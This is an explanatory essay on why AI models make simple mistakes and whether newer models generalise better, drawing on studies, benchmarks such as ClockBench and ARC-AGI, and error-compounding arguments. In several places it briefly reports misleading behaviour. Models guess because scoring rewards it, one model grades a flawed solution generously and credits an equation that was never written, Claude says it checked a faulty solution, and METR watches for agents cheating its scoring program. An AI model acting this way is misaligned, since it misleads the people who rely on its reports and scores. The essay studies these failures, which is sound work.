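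You can test whether an irrelevant fact caused a failure by deleting it and asking again several times. Repeating the original question is not enough, because a model can make the same mistake each time. In Akimitsu's experiment, the irrelevant fact made models without a reasoning mode slightly more consistent, often in giving the same wrong answer, while models that reason by default became slightly less consistent.

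This weakness matters more for AGI than miscounting letters does, since most real work involves deciding which facts are relevant. A user can remove an irrelevant detail only after recognising it, which may be the hardest part of the task. But Akimitsu compared models with one another, not with economics students, and Studdiford and Lupyan found that irrelevant details mislead people too, so we can't judge from Akimitsu's experiment how far models are from human level.

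### Answering without enough computation

A language model calculates each new token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. If the model has to answer immediately, a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. This is a particular problem when the beginning of an answer depends on many intermediate results.

A model that writes the answer to 1,234 × 5,678 from left to right must work out the whole sum before it can be sure of the first digit. Multiplying 1,234 by 5,000, 600, 70 and 8 gives 6,170,000, 740,400, 86,380 and 9,872. The first three add up to 6,996,780, and adding the last brings the total to 7,006,652, which changes the first digit from 6 to 7. If the model writes out the four products first, it can read them back when it adds them up.

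Researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere trained small models on four-digit multiplication. According to Kishor Alo's *এআই কেন সাধারণ গুণ করতে ভুল করে*, an article in a Bengali magazine, models trained in the ordinary way got less than 1% of answers right. When the researchers trained a model to keep track of the running sum at each step, accuracy rose to 99%. So the model could do the calculation internally, but ordinary training hadn't taught it a working method. A model's failure to answer at once doesn't prove that it is too small for the task.

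Reasoning models largely avoid this problem, because each step they write gives them more computation. Running the same model with more reasoning is the simplest way to check whether it needed more computation. In LeGris and colleagues' study of grid puzzles, for example, GPT-OSS-120B did far better at high reasoning effort than at low. A calculator or a short program can also do the computation.

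More reasoning does not remove every weakness, however. On Akimitsu's economics problems without red herrings, models that reason by default got 67% right, compared with 44% for models with no reasoning mode. Adding a red herring lowered their scores by 11 and 14 points respectively, a difference small enough to be chance, so the reasoning models were not clearly better at ignoring irrelevant information.

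Many silly failures come from products that do little reasoning. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy contrasts people who judge AI by ChatGPT's free version or voice mode with people who use the best paid models for professional work. The voice mode might get a simple question wrong while OpenAI's coding agent spends an hour restructuring a large program. It helps to know which model produced an answer and whether it had time to reason before drawing any conclusion about AGI. If a stronger setting gets the question right, the failure mostly reflects what the company chose to offer at that price.

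### Reading a clock

Some models can do the reasoning a task requires but don't get enough detail from the picture to start. One part of the system divides the picture into patches and converts them into lists of numbers for the language model. These numbers may hold enough detail to identify a clock but not to tell exactly where its hands point. The model must also tell the hands apart and combine their positions into a time, so a small error can make the answer wrong by hours.

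ClockBench tests clock reading with 180 clock designs and 720 questions. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for people, as The Decoder reported. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 reached about 50%, compared with about 90% for people, according to Stanford HAI. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

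The evidence about newer models is only indirect. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks showing a requested time, then checked the results with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialist clock-reading program. When the requested time was on a quarter-hour, the specialist program marked about 78% of the clocks correct and GPT-5.6 marked 72%. For other times, the specialist program still marked 78% correct, but GPT-5.6 marked only 51% and Claude 47%. The drawings were probably about equally accurate in both cases, so the general models were probably misreading many of the less usual times. However, nobody checked those drawings by eye.

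The length of the hands may explain some errors in reading clocks. In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a newsletter article, synthsentience reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels but do much worse when it stops short. The hour hand usually stops short, so the model has to judge where it would meet the numbers if extended. This fits models being off by whole hours. The same difficulty could affect a model reading a speedometer or pressure gauge.

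Other errors come from the data models were trained on. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because advertisers prefer how the hands look in that position. Image generators have the same bias. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) tested 20 of them on requests for clocks showing other times, and about a quarter of the dials still showed 10:10. The generators made errors less often when they were also given a reference image.

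To separate these causes, we can look at a model's wrong answers to a varied set of clocks. If many of them are 10:10, familiar images are probably responsible. If they are scattered, the model may be misjudging the positions of the hands. We can then describe a clock it misread, saying for example that the short hand is halfway between four and five and the long hand points at six. A model that answers 4:30 can work out the time from the positions of the hands, so its mistake was in reading those positions from the image.

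Extra reasoning is unlikely to help if the model starts with the wrong information. In one version of ClockBench's leaderboard, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and the version trained to reason scored 14.4%. The two versions were trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the lower score, but it did not make up for weak perception.

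More training has helped only somewhat. Stanford HAI describes a study that trained models on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar designs, but not on photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging which way they pointed. Stanford HAI attributes the errors less to the training data than to difficulty combining several visual cues. But 5,000 similar images are a weak test of what more varied training could do, and the specialist program used by Güzelant and colleagues shows that a computer can learn to read clocks well.

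In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could solve many visual problems that the previous year's models could not, but still had about the geometric ability of young children. It suggests that truly general intelligence may still be far away if models improve dramatically at mathematics and only slightly at seeing. John August saw the same contrast when he asked Claude to help with a jigsaw puzzle. Claude devised a sophisticated way to compare the curved edges, then proposed many impossible matches. A weakness like this counts against a model meeting any definition of AGI that includes vision.

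### Practice where a computer can mark the answer

Developers can give a model far more practice at some skills than at others. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming, where software can check millions of attempts, but no program can reliably check whether a joke is funny or advice is wise. Karpathy argues that this is why AI has improved faster at code than at writing or consulting.

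When software can't mark the answers, developers pay people to demonstrate the skill and write marking guides. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that each skill takes the work of at least hundreds of experts, even one as narrow as polishing Word documents. He also compares the language a person encounters by adulthood, equivalent to about 200 million tokens, with the tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens a leading model trains on, at least 50,000 times as many. People also learn from what they see and touch, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But if models need so much practice for every skill, they will remain weak at the skills nobody has given them enough practice in.

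Training can also develop only part of a skill. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that solve mathematics problems can also mark solutions. They added obvious flaws to correct solutions, for example by shuffling the steps or removing an essential one, but left the final answer correct. All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. GPT-5 detected only 51.6% of the flawed solutions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4%.

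The 195 people in the study solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions. Claude Fable 5 did better at both tasks, although the people had only the easier, primary-school problems. The models were unusual in the size of the gap between the two abilities, which was at least 11 points for Claude Fable 5 and about six for people.

One student used invented principles to assert that 20 of 60 vehicles were trucks, instead of deriving this. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation that wasn't in it. Sun and colleagues suspected that models work out the answer themselves and grade too leniently when the student's answer matches theirs. They tested this on open-weight models by replacing the internal activity produced by a correct final answer with that produced by a wrong one. The models' verdicts often changed, which shows that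 the final answer was influencing their judgement of the reasoning.

Sun and colleagues blame training that rewards correct answers without rewarding careful checking. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because models trained specifically to judge individual steps made similar mistakes. One way to diagnose this kind of problem is to compare closely related skills that have received different amounts of practice, such as solving problems and marking solutions. The obvious remedy is to practise the neglected skill, but this may not work if the model can still score well by taking a shortcut.

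Marking schemes can also encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses at random, but earns nothing if it says "I don't know". Guessing therefore improves the expected score, so developers who select models for high scores will tend to select ones that guess.

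Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and "I don't know" earns zero. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

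A researcher can test whether a model is guessing by telling it about a penalty for wrong answers, or by asking it about people and places that don't exist. If it admits ignorance when the rules reward doing so, the original error came partly from its incentives. Different scoring could reduce this kind of failure without making the model more knowledgeable. But the model must be able to judge how likely it is to be right, and the models in *CogBattery* were worse at that than people.

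### A model that can solve only difficult puzzles

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how training can produce a silly failure. Bhatia trained a language model from scratch to solve the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four board with one empty square until they are in order. The model's vocabulary contained no English, only the 15 tiles, the empty square and a full stop that marked the end of a solution.

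Bhatia generated a million random boards and had a conventional program solve each one. Every training example listed the starting board and then the program's moves, and the model learned to predict the next item in the list. When Bhatia tested it on 3,000 new boards, the model solved all but two, and in 2,996 cases it made exactly the same moves as the program. It could hardly have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards.

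Then Bhatia gave the model a board that needed only one move. The model made several wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. When Bhatia gave it an already solved board, it again moved tiles and ended with an illegal move. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so a user who relied on its confidence would have had no warning.

The cause was the choice of training boards. They were random, and a random board is nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and these are the easiest for people. With a million random boards, there is roughly a 72% chance that the model never saw one of these easy boards as a starting position.

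Yet every training solution passed through a nearly solved board just before the end, so the model had practised the last move a million times, but always after a long series of other moves. It had not learned to make the same move when the puzzle started from a nearly solved board. In this sense it had much of the knowledge it needed but could not use it in a slightly different situation.

Adding easy boards to the training examples would probably fix the problem without showing that the model had become better at generalising. A person who had learned to solve difficult boards would need no extra practice for the easy ones. Large commercial models learn from far more varied material, so we can't assume that they generalise as badly as Bhatia's model. But the experiment shows that near-perfect results on a random sample can hide failures on the simplest cases.

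### Separating the fix from the underlying weakness

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish weaknesses limited to one kind of task from fundamental ones, which come from a model's design or training and affect many tasks. They also warn that a bias developers have reduced in one context can return in another. Tests of a fix should therefore include new questions that could trigger the same problem.

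A weakness that appears in very different tasks is more likely to be fundamental. One candidate is difficulty considering many connected facts at once. In the Kempner Institute's *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, Harvard researchers report that even the most advanced models they tested became much less accurate as the number of interacting factors increased. Some researchers attribute most silly failures to a single weakness in generalisation.

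The table separates what can fix a particular failure from the broader weakness that might remain. The weaknesses in the last column are possibilities to test, and a model may have only some of them.

| Cause | What can fix the particular failure | What may be more general |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens hide the letters | Spelling the word out or running code | Not noticing that the task needs another method |
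| Familiar text suggests the wrong answer | Rewording the question or training on altered versions | Relying on resemblance when a situation is new |
| Irrelevant facts distract the model | Removing those facts | Difficulty deciding which facts matter |
| The model answers with too little computation | More reasoning, a calculator or code | Not recognising when a question needs more work |
| The model misperceives an image | A specialist program or more varied training images | Difficulty combining visual details |
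| Training neglects a skill or rewards guessing | Practice at that skill or penalties for wrong answers | Needing separate practice for each skill and misjudging what it knows |

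## Check whether the same kinds of failure persist in newer models

If developers have fixed particular failures but not the weakness behind them, newer models will pass the old questions but fail new ones of the same kind. If the weakness is gone too, failures should become rare across the category. Since at least 2020, people have argued over which is happening, often by re-testing questions that were already famous.

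### The case that models generalise badly

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala argues that by 2025 the models must have trained on many tasks resembling the ones they failed. If that training did not carry over to puzzles a schoolchild could do, Sotala reasons, it will not carry over to the new situations an AGI would have to handle. A little extra training would fix any of these failures, but an AGI could not depend on someone training it for each new situation in advance.

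Sotala gives other examples besides the sliding puzzle. Several models could not stick to an instruction to ask one question at a time. Someone repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy in a single conversation. While helping with a story, Claude suggested that two federal agents with law enforcement powers pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital. When Sotala asked why they wouldn't just use their authority, Claude immediately agreed. Sotala thinks the models apply a familiar pattern, such as the undercover investigation, without checking whether it suits the situation. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a later post that builds on these examples, compares this to sleepwalking.

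Sutskever's remark that models generalise much worse than people supports Sotala's argument. Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that Sutskever called the problem "very fundamental" and saw no easy fix. Sutskever is hardly a sceptic about language models, since he said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text learns a model of the world.

Mitchell writes that the unhumanlike failures "have not gone away" as models have improved, and she gives an example of how a benchmark can hide them. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its 2021 training cutoff and much worse on later ones, probably because its training data included many of the earlier problems. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result doesn't show that newer models generalise as badly. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that researchers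 still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, which is a reason to be careful about successes as well as failures.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the ARC Prize Foundation's game benchmark, proposes that reasoning models do well in a field if they have enough knowledge of it and a program can check their answers during training. It says human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field in this way. That overstates the contrast because, as readers of Sotala's post pointed out, students often fail to apply what they have learned to a new subject, or to recognise a familiar puzzle after someone changes the names in it. The dispute is therefore about how much worse models are than people, and whether the gap is closing.

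### What the sliding puzzle shows

These are the start and target of Sotala's puzzle. A piece can move up, down or sideways into an empty square next to it.

| | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle row | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom row | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

We can find a lower limit on the number of moves by ignoring that pieces can block each other. Sun has to go one square right and one down, which takes two moves. Snake and Star also need two each, and Leaf, Bell and Flower need three each. That makes 15 in total, so no solution can be shorter. Since a 15-move solution exists, it is the shortest possible.

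Claude found such a solution only after Sotala asked it a general question about how to solve these puzzles. The question did not name a method, so Claude already had the knowledge it needed. Sotala says models can often describe the best way to solve a problem if someone asks, but fail to apply it otherwise.

This detail makes the missing ability look narrower. Claude could describe a suitable method and carry it out by writing code, so the step it lacked was choosing a method before starting. Developers could train a model to take that step on every task, and the habit would help with unfamiliar problems too. In the discussion below the post, Sotala accepted a similar point and lowered the post's estimate of the chance that reasoning models would not change the overall picture from about 70% to at most 30%.

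But the detail also supports Sotala's argument. Real problems rarely come with a question that prompts the solver to think about methods, and much of the difficulty of a new problem is choosing a method. Claude's success also didn't show that it could keep track of six pieces without running code.

Readers then tried the puzzle on other models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 solved it without the preliminary question that Claude had needed, each by writing and running a search program. OpenAI's o4-mini-high also gave the right answer on the day of its release. Sotala's rule that success on a published example proves nothing does not apply to o1, which OpenAI had released months before the post appeared. These were single attempts, but they suggest that not all reasoning models of the time shared the failure.

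One reader tried to solve the puzzle under a model's conditions, using only text, with no drawing or copying. The reader found a 15-move solution, but along the way tried to move a piece into an occupied square, forgot a move and confused the current board with the target. The reader noticed and corrected these mistakes. Claude had made similar ones but said it had checked its solution.

### What happened to Marcus's examples

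In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed absurdly. For example, it gave five as the total number of trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Marcus took such failures as evidence that more text and more computing power would not produce understanding. That August he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published similar failures by GPT-3. It wrote "You are now dead" after a prompt in which a thirsty person absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

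In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gave many of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. The newer model passed between five and seven of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked. In one doubtful case, the speaker grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and the model completed "I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus wanted "English", but Alexander thought "Spanish" was reasonable, since Americans seldom tell each other that they speak English.

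Alexander gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. It now had the thirsty person take a sip to see whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste. It got half a mark for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers, because the lawyer still went to court in a bathing suit but its output included the caveat that this would normally be inappropriate. Alexander also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's, and found no sign that it had.

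Alexander concluded that such failures usually disappear within a year or two, but he did not think this proved Marcus wrong. He gave the example of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot that would start over if someone said "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation. He wrote that a programmer could easily fix that, and ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence.

Marcus granted in his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he said the categories of failure remained: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of people and objects, and non sequiturs. He expected that he and Davis could still find new failures in every category. He also said OpenAI might have added his published examples to its training data, which it kept secret.

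Davis objected that Alexander had re-tested only the prompts that the older models failed, so he could not have noticed any that an older model passed and the newer one failed.

### Why re-testing only failures exaggerates progress

Davis's objection is an example of regression to the mean. If you pick out results because they were bad, some will have been bad luck and will tend to improve on a second test even if nothing else has changed.

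Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, and its developer then releases a new model that is no better. On average, the results would look like this:

| | Questions | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The new model passes 24 of the 40 questions that the old model failed, but it also fails 24 that the old one passed, so its total score is the same. Someone who re-tests only those 40 questions will see the score rise from zero to 60% and miss the new failures.

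The effect is smaller if luck matters less. Suppose instead that both models always get the same 50 questions right, always get the same 30 wrong, and answer each of the other 20 correctly half the time. The old model will again fail about 40, but the new one will get only about five of those right, or 12.5%. Rerunning the old model on the questions it failed shows how large the effect is in a particular case.

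Regression could explain all of Alexander's second result only if the original GPT-3 would have passed about three quarters of those six prompts on another try. That seems unlikely, so there was probably some real improvement. When Davis ran the newer version on all the questions he and Marcus had used, he found fewer bizarre answers and some corrected ones, but also some new errors. Marcus says the overall improvement was much smaller than Alexander's six prompts suggested.

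### GPT-4 and the image bet

GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's article correctly. Regression to the mean can't explain a perfect score unless the model is very good at such questions. Even a model with an 80% chance of getting each one right would get all 15 only about 3.5% of the time.

Training on the published examples is a more plausible explanation, though not a complete one. The online articles that may have been in GPT-4's training data mostly showed the wrong answers, so it could not have just copied the right ones from them. OpenAI might have written correct answers for training, but GPT-4 also answered a couple of reworded versions correctly, although that informal check covered very few questions.

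Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. The bet would not have settled anything, because a model can be much better than its predecessor and still fail at something.

Marcus also described a result that would prove him wrong. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he imagines a "GPT-10" that is just a bigger version of GPT-3. If it could read novels and watch films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh, he would post a video admitting his error. Nobody is likely to test this prediction, because developers have changed much more than the size of their models.

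Marcus put the chance that AI would need a "paradigm shift" at 90%, and Alexander put it at 60%. They could easily disagree about whether reasoning models were such a shift. If reasoning models do count, Marcus was right that scale alone was not enough, but the shift took only a couple of years. For someone asking how far off AGI is, how soon the failures go away matters more than which method gets rid of them.

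Alexander's bet about images was a better test. In 2022 image generators often mixed up the objects in a scene, for example by giving one the colour or position meant for another. Alexander expected slightly better models to solve this, while a reader called Vitor thought it would take something close to general intelligence, so they made a three-year bet. Alexander won in 2025 with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could handle requests such as a raven on someone's shoulder with a key in its beak. They had set the kind of failure and the deadline before the winning model existed, so neither could change the question to suit the result.

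Marcus objected that his harder image tests were at best partly solved. GPT-4o could draw a horse riding a cowboy, one of his earlier challenges, but it made many mistakes when asked to draw a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20. The weakness Vitor had pointed to was largely gone by then, but others remained, such as the bias towards clocks showing 10:10.

### A test that could decide between the two sides

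Marcus and Alexander could both be right about the examples they chose. To decide between them, researchers would need to choose a category of failure in advance and write new questions each time a model is released. One such category is everyday requests in which someone must bring an object along, as in the car wash question. They would check that people find the new questions easy, then give all of them to the old and new models several times and publish every result.

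They would also re-run the old questions for comparison. Suppose an old model gets 30% of each set right. If a new model gets 95% of the old questions right but only 35% of the new ones, its developers have probably trained it on the published examples. If it gets 95% and 90%, it has improved on the whole category.

The questions should come from a clearly defined category, because one as vague as "common sense" would let each side pick examples that suit it. Researchers also should not keep only the questions that current models fail, which is what Wu and colleagues did for SaliTrap, the benchmark of impossible requests. Later models will probably score higher on such a set even if they are no better, because of regression to the mean. Neither SaliTrap nor CORE-100, the paired test based on the car wash question, has yet shown a trend, because each was tested on models from roughly the same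 period.

### Puzzles that developers had not seen

The ARC benchmarks come closer to such a test, because ARC Prize keeps some of the puzzles private and has tested several generations of models on them. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses coloured grids like those of ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles often require combining several rules. People take about five minutes on each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

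In April 2025, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* put the average person's score at 60%. That December, ARC Prize announced that the winner of its annual competition had reached 24%. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90% by July 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 90.4% for Claude Opus 5. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25%, using open-source AI without internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

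The private puzzles were new to the models but similar in kind to the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this. A model invents puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most of the private puzzles would resemble ones it had seen.

ARC Prize thinks something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 wrote that green was 3 and magenta was 6. ARC files use these codes, but the prompt did not mention ARC or include the number for each colour. Gemini had evidently learned from ARC data, though this doesn't show how much the data raised its score.

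A result from the 2026 competition is another reason for caution. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with just 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. GPT-3 was more than two thousand times as large. If a model that small can score so far above o3's 3%, a good score does not require general intelligence.

ARC Prize tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for. The games come without instructions and avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and each has its own rules and goal. The designers considered two games too similar if one program that could solve both was less than half as long as two separate programs put together.

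The scoring makes low results look worse than they might seem. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

*s* = min[1, (*h*/*a*)²].

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that at launch the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model could therefore finish a level and still score close to zero. Even so, scores below 1% showed a large gap, and the gap then closed quickly:

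| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.26% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

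The last two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The developer's features also preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise a long game so that the model can continue. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these features helped GPT-5.6 Sol solve all six levels of one game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game under the official set-up.

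Some of the early failures were therefore partly due to the test conditions. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general features like these if they are available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out software built for the benchmark. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the program's makers knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the useful strategies had come from people.

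GPT-6 Astra also played efficiently. When it could keep its reasoning, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median player who finished the level, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Once a model worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after learning to solve the games.

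### How much of the improvement is generalisation?

The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence of generalisation than the re-runs of Marcus's prompts. GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of games outside the public set, and the designers had tried to make those games unlike one another. Its score of 99.9% is evidence against the view that models cannot learn anything unfamiliar.

But developers have known the general format since ARC-AGI-3 came out, and they could train models to explore and plan in similar games. In July, The Decoder compared Claude Opus 5's results with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 was well ahead of Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but only matched it on Witness. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse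 than the older Opus 4.8.

That is the kind of backsliding Davis had warned about, and Alexander's method would have missed it. Ning thinks the result is consistent with a model that has practised this type of game, though we can't tell from the scores what Anthropic used for training. The result also covers only one game and one older model, so we can't infer from it how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

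Newer ARC benchmarks have stayed difficult for less time. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models went from about 3% to over 90% in 15 months. On ARC-AGI-3, they went from below 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, with their memory features on. Better generalisation would produce this pattern, but so would developers getting faster at preparing for a well-known test.

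The first scores on ARC-AGI-4 may help distinguish between these explanations. ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Models finished before then can't have practised its format, so good first scores would show that their skills carry over. If scores start near zero and rise only after the format is public, practice will be the more likely explanation.

Even a low starting score would need careful interpretation. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on the previous year's competition, ARC Prize says it designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Such tasks will exist until models match people at everything, and a benchmark built from them can't show how common they are. A high score is limited evidence too. ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which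 many real problems lack.

### When the argument stops being testable

Sotala is right that success on a published example may tell us nothing, and a short calculation shows why. Let *W* be the claim that models generalise too weakly to become AGI. Before we test a model,

P(*W*) = P(*W* | fail) × P(fail) + P(*W* | pass) × P(pass).

Our current confidence in *W* is a weighted average of the confidence we would have after a failure and after a pass. So if a failure would raise our confidence, a pass must lower it.

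Suppose we give *W* a 50% chance, and expect a model to fail a new puzzle 90% of the time if *W* is true and 50% of the time if *W* is false. A failure would raise our belief in *W* to 64%, and a pass would lower it to 17%. But if the puzzle becomes famous and developers train on it, a new model might be 99% likely to pass whether or not *W* is true, so a pass would leave our belief at 50%.

This reasoning doesn't cover new puzzles. If someone counts every new failure as evidence for weak generalisation and dismisses every success as the result of training, their confidence can only increase. Their argument is then no longer testable, and their examples should not persuade anyone else. To keep it testable, they have to say in advance which successes would count against it.

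Sotala does this to some extent. The post says that its argument would be weakened if generalisation again improved with model size as quickly as it used to. It also predicts that models will keep improving at mathematics and programming without producing many new results. That prediction has failed in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, and Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sotala also expected models to generalise badly outside subjects where a computer can check the answers, and success in mathematics is much weaker evidence about that.

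Optimists can make their claims untestable too. If they respond to every failure by saying we should wait for the next model, no failure will ever count against their view. Alexander avoided this in the image bet by accepting a deadline. Someone who thinks the car wash failures will disappear could likewise predict, for example, that by the end of 2027 the leading models will match people on 100 newly written errands, only some of which require bringing an object along.

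## Work out what errors cost on long tasks

If newer models still made a certain silly mistake, but only once in a thousand steps, someone having a short conversation would hardly ever see it. An agent that needs a thousand steps to finish a job would make it once on average. That one mistake could spoil the whole job, depending largely on whether anyone notices it in time.

### The argument that small errors compound

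If a model has a probability *e* of making an error at each step, and the errors are independent, the probability that it completes *n* steps without an error is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this comes to 37%. With 5,000 steps it is below 1%.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known person to use this formula against language models. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defined *e* as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. He concluded that autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making the argument in September 2025.

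The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself called a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). More importantly, the formula also assumes that the model never recovers from an error. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, accepts the algebra but asks whether either assumption holds for systems that check their work as they go. The discussion below *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the simple counterexample of a model that reasons in writing and can put down a wrong answer, detect the mistake and replace the answer.

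Suppose a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens while solving a mathematics problem. If each token had a 0.1% chance of permanently ruining the answer, the model would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need that chance to be below 0.007%. Models that regularly solve such problems must therefore make very few mistakes or recover from most of them.

We can add recovery to the formula. If the model, or something checking it, catches and repairs a fraction *c* of the errors, the probability of finishing with none left is

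[1 − *e*(1 − *c*)]ⁿ.

If checks catch nine errors in ten and the model repairs all of those, the 37% figure for a thousand steps rises to 90%. If it properly repairs only half of the errors caught, the figure is 58%.

LeCun's formula is therefore correct for errors that nobody repairs, but we can't use it to work out how common those errors are. To find out, we can measure how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

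### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses estimates instead.

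An agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for instance by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's success on tasks of different lengths:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

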